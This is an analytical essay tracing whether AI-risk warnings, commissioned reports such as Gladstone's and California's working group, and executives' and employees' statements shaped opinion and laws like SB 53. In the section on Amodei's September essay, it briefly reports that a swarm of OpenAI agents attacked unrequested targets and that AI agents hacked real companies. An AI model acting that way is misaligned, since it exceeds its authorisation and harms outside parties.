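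The May 2023 peak is fairly good evidence that the statement led people to search for the phrase, since few had done so before. The data are much weaker evidence that the statement failed to raise interest in regulation. Google sets the highest point on these charts at 100 and scales everything else to it, without publishing the number of searches. If searches for "AI regulation" had tripled from 1 to 3 in June 2023, the increase would be almost invisible beside the much larger peak for "AI suicide".

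People who want regulation also have little reason to search Google for "AI regulation". They might search for a particular bill, or write to their representative without searching at all. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that search data are a limited and volatile measure of public interest. Even so, the timing of the 2025 increase counts against the view that executives control the debate. A family's loss and the lawsuit that followed appear to have driven more interest in regulation than the statement the executives signed.

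### Agreement with the extinction statement

Surveys on the 2023 statement show what people thought of it, but not whether it persuaded them. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59 percent of Americans agreed with the statement and 26 percent disagreed. The research organisation then surveyed a new sample and asked people to explain their answers. Of those who disagreed, 36 percent said other problems were more important, 23 percent rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and 22 percent thought AI was not a threat yet.

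Many of the critics objected to the comparison with nuclear war and pandemics, and Rethink Priorities points out that they might still support action to reduce the risks from AI. Agreement with the statement is just as hard to interpret. In another of the organisation's 2023 surveys, quoted in *Effective AI Outreach*, only 22 percent thought that AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years. Many people therefore probably agreed with the statement without expecting the disaster it describes. That is reasonable, since an unlikely disaster can still deserve attention, but it means that the 59 percent who agreed were probably less alarmed than the figure might suggest.

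To learn whether the statement changed opinion, researchers would have had to ask the same question before its release, or show the statement to a random half of their sample and then ask everyone about AI policy. Rethink Priorities did neither, because it was studying reactions to the statement. Its respondents read a sentence written for scientists and executives to sign and said whether they agreed. An official who cited the 59 percent as a spontaneous public call for action would be attributing the signatories' words to the public.

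### An exposé of home health care fraud

Even when news changes public opinion, that change may not be what changes policy. Cook, Tyler and colleagues (1983) studied an American television exposé of fraud in home health care in *Media and agenda setting*. They knew about the broadcast in advance, so they interviewed members of the public, interest group leaders and government policymakers before and after it. They also assigned some members of the public to watch it.

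The televised exposé changed how important the public and policymakers thought the issue was, and changes in policy followed. Cook, Tyler and colleagues concluded that the shift in public opinion did not lead to the new policy. They traced the policy changes to journalists and Senate staff, who had been working together before the programme aired. Someone who had only the polls and the dates would probably have missed this and concluded that the exposé alarmed the public and that public pressure moved the government.

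*What Moves Public Opinion?* (1987) cites the study as evidence that the media influence which problems people consider important. That is correct, but it omits the result most relevant to the AI debate, which is that policy activity came before the coverage that people would naturally assume caused it.

The study's evidence is stronger for its finding about viewers, which is supported by an experiment, than for its finding about policy, which depends on interviews and a single case. The Senate staff may also have cooperated because they expected the broadcast to attract attention. If so, expected publicity influenced policy, even though the public's actual reaction did not. The case also does not show that officials created a debate by themselves, since journalists worked with them and may have had the idea first.

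No one seems to have repeated the study with a story about AI. Researchers would need a news organisation to tell them about an investigation before publishing it, as Axios could have done with its November 2026 report on fears inside OpenAI and Anthropic. They could then survey the public before and after the story ran, and ask senators' staff what they already knew and were already drafting.

### Citing demand that a warning did not create

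A politician can cite public demand after a warning even if the warning changed nobody's opinion. Suppose 64 percent of voters want an AI law in April, several chief executives warn of disaster in May, and 64 percent still want the law in June. A senator who then says "Americans are demanding action" would be right that most voters favour a law, but would be wrong to credit the warning for that support or to cite the headlines as proof of public alarm.

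The date of a poll matters too. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 press release cited a poll taken before the extinction statement came out, so the statement can't have shaped respondents' views, although earlier warnings may have.

Warnings can also affect policy without changing public opinion. An executive may persuade a senator directly, which is why some researchers run their experiments on legislators and their staff. The senator may then justify the resulting bill by saying that voters are worried. Even if they are, their worry did not produce the bill. An experiment on the public would correctly find that the warning had no effect on opinion, but would miss its effect on the law.

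## Tracing government-commissioned reports from contract to law

Documents may show when an executive or adviser has persuaded officials directly, which opinion polls do not. Commissioned reports are unusually easy to study this way, because a government must sign a contract or appoint a panel before anyone starts writing. Source tracing means following a claim, phrase or figure back through documents to whoever first put it forward. Process tracing means testing rival explanations of one case against evidence that makes each more or less likely. These methods give different results for two American reports on AI risk. The State Department commissioned one, which seems to have led to no law. The other, commissioned by California's governor, did precede a law, but a state senator had already tried to pass most of that law.

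### How to trace a source

A researcher starts with a law, a speech or a committee paper and lists everything it cites in support. The researcher then checks what each cited document relies on, and continues until reaching someone who measured something, saw something or simply asserted the claim. For every document, the researcher records who paid for it, whom its writers interviewed and who saw it before publication. The researcher also compares wording, because if two documents contain the same unusual phrase, one writer probably read the other, or both read a third. The dates limit who could have copied whom.

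A congressional hearing in June 2025 shows why the original source of a claim matters. According to the transcript, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi displayed a poster about a press report that OpenAI's chief scientist had wanted to "build a bunker" before releasing human-level AI. Minutes later a witness, Mark Beall, referred back to Krishnamoorthi and said that the architects of these systems "are purchasing remote bunkers", turning one man's wish into purchases by several people. Anyone who later quoted Beall could cite testimony to Congress, but the claim goes back through the poster to a reporter, and from there to whoever heard the scientist speak.

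People also pick up ideas in unrecorded conversations, so the oldest document that source tracing finds is only the earliest known source. Even a complete record of where an idea came from doesn't show whether the idea made a difference.

### A worked likelihood ratio

Process tracing is meant to answer that second question. Suppose that newspapers begin calling for an AI law in March and a minister introduces one in June. Either the minister had already decided on a law before the campaign began, or the campaign persuaded her. A draft of the bill dated January would be evidence that she had already decided.

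To weigh the draft, the researcher estimates how often such a document would exist under each explanation. Say that it would exist in 80 percent of cases in which the minister had already decided, and in 10 percent of cases in which she had not, since civil servants also draft bills that no minister intends to use. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.1, or 8. The rule for updating is

*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

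If the researcher initially thought an early decision was half as likely as a successful press campaign, the odds were 1 to 2. Multiplying them by the ratio of 8 gives odds of 4 to 1 in favour of an early decision, a probability of 80 percent. The estimates are judgments, and different ones can change the result. If civil servants draft unwanted bills so often that a draft would exist in 40 percent of the campaign cases, the ratio falls to 2 and the odds of an early decision are only even.

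Finding no draft is also evidence against an early decision, but how strong it is depends on how likely the search was to find one. With the original estimates, if a search certain to find any existing draft found nothing, the probability of an early decision would fall from 33 to 10 percent. If the search would find only half of existing drafts, the probability would fall to 24 percent.

In the elite-led reading, officials moved first and the debate followed. The clearest evidence against it would be February minutes in which the minister rejected the bill, together with an April memo that reopened the question because of letters and articles. If critics outside government proposed a clause before it appeared in the bill, that would also count against the reading, at least for that clause. Even the January draft is not conclusive, because the minister may have ordered it in anticipation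 of the campaign.

### The Gladstone report, from briefing to headline

On 11 March 2024 TIME published an exclusive, *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, on a 247-page report that warned of an "extinction-level threat to the human species". Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs government employees on AI, had written the report for the State Department. TIME's full headline correctly describes it as government-commissioned, but the company had approached the government first.

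Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the brothers who run Gladstone, began briefing American officials in 2021. They say many officials agreed that the risks were significant but thought another department should deal with them. Late that year they found the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which deals with chemical, biological and nuclear risks. After more briefings, the bureau invited bids in October 2022 for a report that could help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone won the contract, which was dated November and worth $250,000, according to public records. These two dates explain why accounts of the starting date differ. Jeremie Harris gave October in an interview for VentureBeat's *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety*, while GZERO's *Avoiding extinction*, another interview with him, gives November.

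The bureau invited the bids before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so the public debate that followed ChatGPT cannot have prompted the commission. Harris told GZERO that an earlier model, GPT-3, had convinced the brothers in 2020 that AI would advance much faster. On this account, the brothers became alarmed first and then alarmed some officials, who paid the brothers' company, Gladstone, to investigate. But TIME points out that the finished report urged the government to invest heavily in educating officials about AI, which is Gladstone's business. Harris told VentureBeat that the company had taken no outside funding and had no ties to organisations with a stake in its conclusions.

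*Defense in Depth*, the report's executive summary (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), describes conversations with more than 200 people, including American, British and Canadian officials, AI safety organisations, cloud computing providers and contacts at the leading AI companies. Harris said that the team spoke to company executives and also to people sceptical of AI risk. The team also held workshops at which weapons experts from across the American government looked for flaws in its recommendations. Officials who read the finished report were therefore partly reading what their own colleagues had said. That is normal in a consultation, but it means the report was not entirely outside advice.

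Of the summary's 14 references, two lead to an earlier document by Gladstone itself and one to an academic paper. The other eleven lead to AI companies, through the companies' own publications, remarks by their leaders or press articles about them. Harris and colleagues cite four items for the claim that AI is creating risks comparable to weapons of mass destruction: Gladstone's earlier document, the academic paper, a 2022 tweet by Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Senate testimony by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Since two of these come from Anthropic, the four items represent three sources, including Gladstone itself.

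For the claim that people at the leading companies have acknowledged the dangers, the summary cites three press articles, two of which cover the extinction statement of May 2023. Citing executives is reasonable here, because the claim is about what they have said. But it can lead to double counting when someone later adds up the warnings. Egan, in *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*, a CNN report on Gladstone's findings, placed them in a "growing list of warnings" that also included the extinction statement. Gladstone had used that statement as evidence and had interviewed people at the companies whose chiefs signed it, so the two warnings were not independent.

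One figure can't be traced at all because the experts behind it gave their answers in private. Gladstone asked experts at the leading companies to estimate the chance that an AI incident in 2024 would lead to "global and irreversible effects". As Egan reported, their answers ranged from 4 to 20 percent, and Gladstone warned that these were informal and probably subject to bias. Any article that repeats the range, however official it makes the figure sound, relies on estimates from an unknown number of unnamed employees.

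### What happened to the Gladstone report

The report carried a notice that its contents "do not reflect the views" of the State Department or the government, and a department official repeated this to CNN. Contractors often print such notices, so this one would probably have appeared whether or not the department liked the report, and it is almost no evidence either way. The department also did not answer TIME's repeated requests for comment, including a question about whether it had decided to monitor AI. This is better evidence that officials did not commission the report to create pressure for a policy they already wanted, because they would probably have promoted it if they had.

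The White House did not take up the recommendations either. In a response to CNN, its spokesperson praised President Biden's executive order on AI, signed the previous October, and urged Congress to legislate. Gladstone's most drastic proposal was to make it illegal to train AI models with more than a certain amount of computing power. Greg Allen, a policy expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to adopt it without some outside shock.

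The report got a friendlier reception in Congress but had little effect there. SAN's *Senate chairman says Congress ‘hardly up to the challenge’ of regulating AI* reports that several members thought the ideas sounded viable. Senator Dick Durbin doubted that the committees knew enough to act on them, and Senator Josh Hawley said that technology companies would block any bill they disliked. Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal already had their own plan for an independent body to license AI systems, similar to the agency Gladstone proposed, so even if Congress had later created one, that would not have shown that the report was responsible.

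Beall, the third author, had left Gladstone before the report came out. On the day of its release he launched a political action committee, Americans for AI Safety, which aimed to get a law through Congress by the end of 2024. Congress did not pass the law. Harris told VentureBeat that Gladstone had no part in the timing of the launch. Beall said that "a vast majority of Americans are concerned about catastrophic risks". Neither the committee nor the report could have had much effect on voters that day, so he was not yet citing concern that he had helped to create.

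The clearest later trace of the report is in Beall's own testimony. At the June 2025 hearing, he urged Congress to set up a classified programme to measure "loss of control risk and weaponization risk", the two categories around which Gladstone had organised its report. He presented this as his own recommendation, though the committee chairman had introduced him as a co-founder of Gladstone. Clark also testified at the hearing. Legislators might have counted the two men as independent experts, although the report's summary had cited a tweet by Clark.

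No bill or agency paper seems to cite the report as a reason to act, though an internal State Department memo might, and a reference in a long hearing record would be easy to miss. The State Department paid for the warning, the press covered it, and then the department distanced itself. The suspicion that officials create the debate they later cite requires them to cite it, and as far as public documents show, they did not cite this report.

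### SB 1047, the working group and SB 53

In California a law did follow a commissioned report, and committee papers record the legislative text at several stages. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025), in *The State of State AI Law*, describe it as the first American bill, state or federal, to focus on extreme risks from the most advanced AI models. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024) shows that by 20 March the bill included safeguards against critical harm, a state body for AI and a public computing cluster for research. Both houses passed the final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), at the end of August.

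Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not "wait for a major catastrophe", but objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and was not based on empirical analysis. He then appointed a working group of experts, whose three leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whom PYMNTS's *As Congress Considers a Ban On State AI Regs* (2025) describes as a critic of the bill.

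Wiener meanwhile started again with a smaller bill, SB 53. According to the *Senate Judiciary Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025), the 27 March 2025 version covered only the computing cluster and whistleblower protection. The working group had released a draft report that month and published the final one on 17 June. By 8 July Wiener had added safety and transparency duties to the bill. The legislature passed it in September, and Newsom signed it.

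Three analyses by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection allow a comparison of the texts. *SB 1047* (2024) summarises the earlier bill as of June 2024. *SB 53* (2025), written for a hearing on 16 July, matches Wiener's new provisions with passages from the report. A second analysis of the new bill, also titled *SB 53* (2025) and dated 11 September, covers the text shortly before it passed.

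| Provision | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 53, March 2025 | Working group report, June 2025 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety plan | Yes, with a copy to the state | No | Favours disclosure of risks and safeguards | Yes, published |
| Incident reports | From developers, within 72 hours | No | From developers, plus voluntary reports from users | From developers, within 15 days; the public may also report |
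| Public report on each new model | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | Suggests covering more than breaches of law | Yes, for some employees |
| Outside audits or assessments | Audits from 2028 | No | Favours outside assessment | No required audits |
| Public computing cluster | Yes | Yes | No passage quoted by the committee | Yes |

The report was not the origin of the policy, since most of the law was already in Wiener's first bill a year earlier. That bill is the same kind of evidence as the January draft in the invented example, but with a much higher likelihood ratio. An earlier bill containing safety plans and incident reports is what we would expect if Wiener already wanted them, and it could hardly exist if the working group had given him the idea.

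Shared wording supports this. Both bills apply to models trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", a measure of how much calculation goes into training. The working group's report pointed to the European Union's lower threshold of 10^25 and recommended using computing power, if at all, only as a first filter, so Wiener did not get the wording from there. Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the phrase before either bill did. Other shared passages are less informative. Both bills define artificial intelligence in the same long sentence, but it closely follows a definition that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had published for governments to use.

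Matching numbers can also be misleading evidence of copying. SB 1047 and the July 2025 amendments to SB 53 both set a threshold of $100 million, but in SB 1047 it is the cost of training a model and in SB 53 it is a developer's yearly revenue. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributes the revenue figure to a proposal that Anthropic had published nine days before the hearing. By September the legislature had raised the revenue threshold to $500 million.

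### What the California report changed

The report did influence the law. The working group recommended combining compulsory incident reports from developers with voluntary ones from users, and SB 53 lets members of the public report incidents. The committee's summary of SB 1047 lists no such provision, and no counterpart to SB 53's public report on each new model. These provisions entered SB 53 within three weeks of the final report. In a hearing transcript on CalMatters, a California news site, Wiener says he incorporated "aspects" of the report into the bill.

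Wiener's own account is weaker evidence than it may seem. He needed the signature of the governor who had appointed the working group, so he had good reason to credit the group whether or not it had influenced him. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision* describes the bill both as enacting the group's recommendations and as turning voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law. The committee also mentions SB 1047 and the EU's AI Act as inspirations. Because the law has so many possible origins, a match between it and the report on a common idea such as published safety plans is very little evidence that the report influenced the law.

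The bill departed from the report where the report's recommendations met organised opposition. The group had argued that developers alone could not fully understand the risks of their models and that outside assessment was essential. In July Wiener agreed to compulsory audits from 2030, but by September he had dropped them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. The maximum fine also fell from $10 million to $1 million, and contractors lost their protection as whistleblowers.

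Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047 does not explain why he signed SB 53. He had complained that SB 1047 applied only to the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security", but SB 53 is narrower still. It uses the same computing threshold and imposes its main duties only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. It also dropped the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, the requirement that developers be able to shut their models down, and the new state regulator. Newsom probably signed SB 53 largely because it required much less of companies, and the report probably made his change of position easier to explain.

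The report seems to have given Wiener grounds for a law he already wanted and changed some of its details, and it probably helped to get the law signed. Helping to get it signed may have been the most important effect, since Wiener's support alone had not been enough in 2024. A draft of SB 53 from early 2025 that already contained the transparency duties, if one exists, would suggest that Wiener was holding them back until he could cite the report in their support. A message from the governor's office promising to sign only a bill based on the report would suggest that there would have been no law without it.

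Phillips-Robins and Singer attribute the focus on transparency partly to the public controversy over SB 1047, in which companies, researchers and campaigners argued about liability, surveillance and the effect on freely available models. If they are right, California's policy was partly discourse-led, because debate outside the legislature weakened it and delayed it by a year. However, their article is not a fully independent source, because Singer co-wrote the California report and another of the working group's leaders, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, is president of the Carnegie Endowment, which published the article.

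None of this was strictly circular citation, because Wiener cited a report that his opponent in the veto fight had commissioned and a critic of his first bill had led. The legislative papers for SB 1047 contain a closer example. As evidence of the danger, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted a passage from the state Senate's analysis that quotes the 2023 extinction statement. The Center for AI Safety had organised that statement, and its advocacy arm was one of the bill's official sponsors. The committee named both the organiser and the sponsor, so an attentive reader could make the connection, and the hundreds of people who signed the statement were not endorsing SB 1047 by doing so. But the Senate and Assembly analyses were repeating the statement's warning, so the three documents should not be counted as independent warnings.

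### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report began as advice that governments openly commissioned at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. They chose Yoshua Bengio to lead it. Nearly 100 experts from 30 countries produced the January 2025 edition, which sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society.

California legislators used the report to answer critics who thought the evidence too thin for a law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted a passage about what the experts call an evidence dilemma, in which acting early might prove "ineffective or unnecessary", while waiting for stronger evidence might leave society unprepared. Experts who had merely been told to justify regulation would have had little reason to include the warning about acting early. The committee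 quoted both sides of the dilemma and added that experts disagree considerably about rogue AI, so its readers could see that the report did not settle the question.

California had not commissioned the international report, so its legislators were citing someone else's work. A minister from a government that did commission it could avoid circularity by saying so, as Rishi Sunak did with his government's own analysis in 2023. It also helps if listeners can check the evidence. They can look up a published experiment cited in the international report without trusting Bengio or any minister, but they can't check what an unnamed employee told Gladstone.

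The committee introduced the report as the work of "one of the 'godfathers of AI'", which accurately describes Bengio but leaves out the governments involved. The committee also cited the extinction statement, which Bengio had signed. The two sources therefore overlap, but only slightly, because the report has many other contributors.

Even when governments commission reports openly, they choose the question, which is a kind of influence that source tracing can easily miss. This report covers general-purpose AI and leaves out autonomous weapons, on the grounds that these typically use narrower systems built for the purpose. Even if every expert wrote exactly what they believed, a legislator who relied on the report would learn nothing from it about autonomous weapons.

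## Tracing executives' statements and testimony into speeches and bills

A chief executive's warning usually leaves less paperwork than a commissioned report because it involves no contract. But it has a date, exact wording and often an organiser, so we can still check who used an idea first. In both 2023 and 2026, legislators were working on AI rules before executives issued their best-known warnings. The executives may have supplied particular provisions, but in 2026 one of them took his main slogan from employees of the AI companies.

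### Altman's testimony of 16 May 2023

Sam Altman of OpenAI testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023, alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor who often criticises AI companies. Congress chooses when witnesses testify and on what subject. The subcommittee's chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal, issued the invitations, and the minority party had a right to call its own witnesses.

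Blumenthal wanted AI legislation before he heard from Altman. In his opening remarks at the hearing, he said that Congress had failed to act in time on social media and had to do better on AI. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had announced in April that he was working on AI rules. Common Dreams' *Mainstream Media Gives Congress an Unearned Redemption Arc on AI* (2023) cites a *New York Times* article from early March in which legislators were already discussing regulation. So the hearing can't have given Congress the idea of regulating AI, though it may have affected what kind of regulation senators preferred.

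Blumenthal also brought up extinction, reading from a blog post that Altman had written in 2015, before co-founding OpenAI. The post called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. After Marcus pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear, Altman said that the industry could cause significant harm to the world. A reader who saw only that answer in a news report would think Altman had come to Congress to raise the alarm, when a senator and a critic had pressed him to repeat his earlier warning.

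When Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what rules they would write, Altman proposed a new agency to license the most capable AI systems. Montgomery, the other company's witness, disagreed. In September 2023 Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley published their plan for an independent licensing body. Altman's support probably helped, because licensing is easier to defend when a company that would need a licence has asked for it. The senators could also have drawn on Senator Michael Bennet's 2022 proposal for a federal agency for digital platforms. Both senators heard Altman in person, so any influence he had on them did not depend on the press.

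Later documents tend to cite testimony directly. The Gladstone report cited Senate testimony by Dario Amodei of Anthropic as evidence of danger. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei linked to his July 2023 testimony to show that his company had long supported regulation. That is a fair use, since he cited the testimony as a record of what he had said, not as evidence that he was right.

The press coverage mattered more for how Congress looked. Within ten days of the hearing, the *New Yorker* and *Wired* both ran headlines to the effect that Congress wanted to regulate AI but did not know how. Common Dreams objects that such articles excuse legislators for doing nothing and make their reliance on executives look like diligence. Its example is the *Times*'s coverage of a closed-door session that senators were planning for September 2023, which paid much less attention to the civil rights and labour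 groups on the guest list than to Altman, Elon Musk and the heads of Google and Microsoft. Power indexing would predict such coverage, but examples that a critic picked to make a case can't show how typical it is.

### From the extinction statement to von der Leyen's speech

The Center for AI Safety released the extinction statement on 30 May, two weeks after the hearing. Musk, Yoshua Bengio and many others had already signed an open letter in March calling for a pause in AI development. Altman and Amodei did not sign that letter, but they signed the May statement, which did not call for a pause or any other specific measure.

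News outlets shifted the emphasis from scientists to executives within hours. The Center for AI Safety headed its press release "Top AI Scientists Warn". DW noted that Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio came before the chief executives in the list of signatories, but its headline referred to "top AI executives". *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), in the *New York Times*, described the signatories as more than 350 "executives, researchers and engineers working in A.I.", which leaves out the philosophers, climate scientists and pandemic researchers whom the organisers also listed.

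The press release gives no total for academics, but it names 15 signatories: three chief executives of AI companies, five other people who worked at Google or OpenAI, six current or retired professors, and a former president of Estonia. (Hinton, who had just left Google, counts as a professor here.) The organisers chose these names for their fame, so the proportions may not hold for the whole list. Still, the names show that "industry leaders" described only some of the signatories. Reporters may have preferred executives because executives decide what their companies release, or because people warning about their own product make a better story.

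Curzon reported in *Digital Leaders Urge Action Against “Risk of Extinction From AI”* that Altman was due to meet Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, that same week. A plan to meet is not evidence of what they discussed, but the AI Act was an obvious subject. Altman had recently threatened to leave Europe over the law. Two committees of the European Parliament had backed rules for models like OpenAI's on 11 May, five days before he testified in Washington. DW also reported that Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, would meet Altman in June to discuss how OpenAI would comply.

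Von der Leyen quoted the statement to the European Parliament on 13 September, more than three months later, and credited it to "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts". She credits the same three groups in the official French text, *Discours sur l'état de l'Union 2023 de la Présidente von der Leyen* (von der Leyen, 2023). Neither version mentions a poll or Altman's testimony. Her description is closer to the list of signatories than to the headlines, so her speechwriters probably worked from the statement itself.

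A report by the Italian news agency ANSA made the link between the extinction warning and policy look closer than it was. In her speech, von der Leyen quoted the warning and then set out three lines of policy: the AI Act, a global panel on AI, and support for innovation. ANSA opened with the panel and placed the warning straight after her call for a global approach. Someone who read only that report could think she had proposed the panel in response to the warning.

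The AI Act predates the statement, so the statement is more likely to have influenced von der Leyen's proposal for a global panel. But France and Canada had already announced plans in 2018 for an AI panel modelled on the climate one. Von der Leyen wanted her panel to include technology companies, scientists and independent experts. A seat would be a real gain for the companies, and the charge of capture would be much stronger if notes of the planned meeting showed Altman asking for one. The statement contains no proposal for a panel, and its most likely effect on the speech was to make an existing programme sound more urgent.

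### The employees' letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning the use of AI to help build better AI. The copy of the list that akrolsmir saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The blogger Zvi gives a slightly later total of 1,224 in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

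The letter asked for preparation, not a slowdown, as both Zvi and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stress. Headlines blurred this distinction. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), in *Fortune*, said the workers wanted help with "an AI slowdown plan". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) cited the letter as a sign of momentum for "an AI pause or pacing mechanism". A senator who cited such articles as proof that AI workers wanted a pause would be attributing to the workers a request they had avoided making.

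Most of these employees are not elites, since an ordinary engineer has no direct way to get an opinion into the news, although more than a thousand of them together do. They also had help from Encode AI, an advocacy group that was among the organisers, and The Decoder reports that some senior staff signed. So the letter came from neither the chief executives nor the general public.

The chief executives answered quickly. In a response Zvi reproduces, OpenAI agreed that the world might at some point need to pace AI progress. According to Axios, Altman said on 29 July that he had discussed the "need" to slow down. He may have held this view for months, but the employees made their request public first.

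Their wording then spread to five state legislators who had sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California. On 3 September, the five published their own appeal, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), which called for "coordinated initiatives to pace the frontier of AI development". They asked the companies to agree on limits that outsiders could verify, because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

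### Amodei's September call

About ten days later, over the weekend of 12 and 13 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay that took its title from the employees' slogan. He linked to their website and went further than they had, arguing that companies had to slow down now. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that those in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then seek a wider agreement, including with authoritarian states.

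The order of events suggests that legislators and employees influenced Amodei at least as much as he influenced them. He could have been planning the essay before the letter. In June he had published another essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which compared political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-moving tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, and AI to the hobbits trying to hurry him. But the slogan came from the employees, and five legislators had publicly asked companies like his for a verifiable agreement before he offered to help make one.

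Amodei said he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development since about the summer, and because of the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. The state legislators also cited reports of AI agents hacking real companies, as did a coalition of campaign groups in a letter to Senate leaders that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) signed on 16 September. When three separate parties cite the same recent events, a common cause is a more likely explanation than each having persuaded the next. This isn't certain, because people also choose reasons that will appeal to their audience.

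The coalition's letter contains a mild form of circular citation. The coalition urged the Senate to act at "a moment of rising public concern", and two of the signatories had worked to raise that concern. One was Encode AI, which had helped to organise the employees' letter, and the other was the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement. However, there were many other signatories, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, and the letter relied mainly on incidents and whistleblowers' accounts, which the Senate could investigate for itself.

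### The White House accord and the December bills

Legislators were already working on several bills before Amodei's essay appeared. On 4 June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a draft by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. By 27 July, when *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) appeared, the draft had become a numbered bill, the FRONTIER Act. The employees' letter followed a day later. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. On 15 September, Solender attributed a bipartisan push by Hawley and Blumenthal to "AI panic", but at least one such effort had begun before Amodei's essay.

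The change in Trahan's bill is a better place to look for outside influence than the bill's existence. The June draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years. The version before Congress in December leaves stronger state laws in place, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The campaign groups had asked for this in their letter of 16 September. The letter might have helped, but so might the summer's incidents, the state legislators or the Democrats' victory in the November elections. Dated drafts could narrow down the possible causes. If Trahan had dropped the three-year override by August, for example, neither the letter nor the elections could have been the reason.

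On 29 September, President Trump instead signed an accord with six AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, on what his administration calls "super intelligence". The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At the ceremony, the vice president praised working with companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

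The accord came just over two weeks after Amodei's essay. Officials could have drafted an agreement with six companies in that time, but they had probably started earlier. Only drafts or invitations from the summer could confirm this. The accord also contradicts the essay's central point, since Amodei wanted companies to slow down and the White House wanted them to press ahead.

In November, Amodei outlined a law with five elements in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026): risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, limits on AI that improves itself, and a way of governing the overall pace. He noted that the accord had "advocated similar steps" to his proposal on evaluators. Anthropic had signed the accord, so he was partly citing his own company's commitment, but he presented it as a sign of progress and not as an independent endorsement. The citation is therefore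 circular only if a reader forgets that Anthropic signed the accord.

By early December Congress had three serious proposals on the most advanced AI, apart from the bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy had published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Hashim and colleagues point out that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The department already houses the government's centre for testing AI, so the sponsors could easily have chosen it without copying one another or a company's proposal.

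Schiff's licensing scheme resembles what Altman proposed in his 2023 testimony, but Hashim and colleagues describe it as putting the Trump administration's current practice into law. The bill's drafters could have drawn on that practice or on the Blumenthal–Hawley plan, so the resemblance is weak evidence that Altman influenced the bill.

Beyer's sponsorship is also evidence against a 2023 prediction. Common Dreams had used him as its main example of a legislator with a financial incentive not to restrain AI companies, because he had traded shares in Alphabet and Microsoft while serving on a House science subcommittee. Three years later, he sponsored one of the strictest AI proposals Congress has seen.

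### Evaluators inside companies

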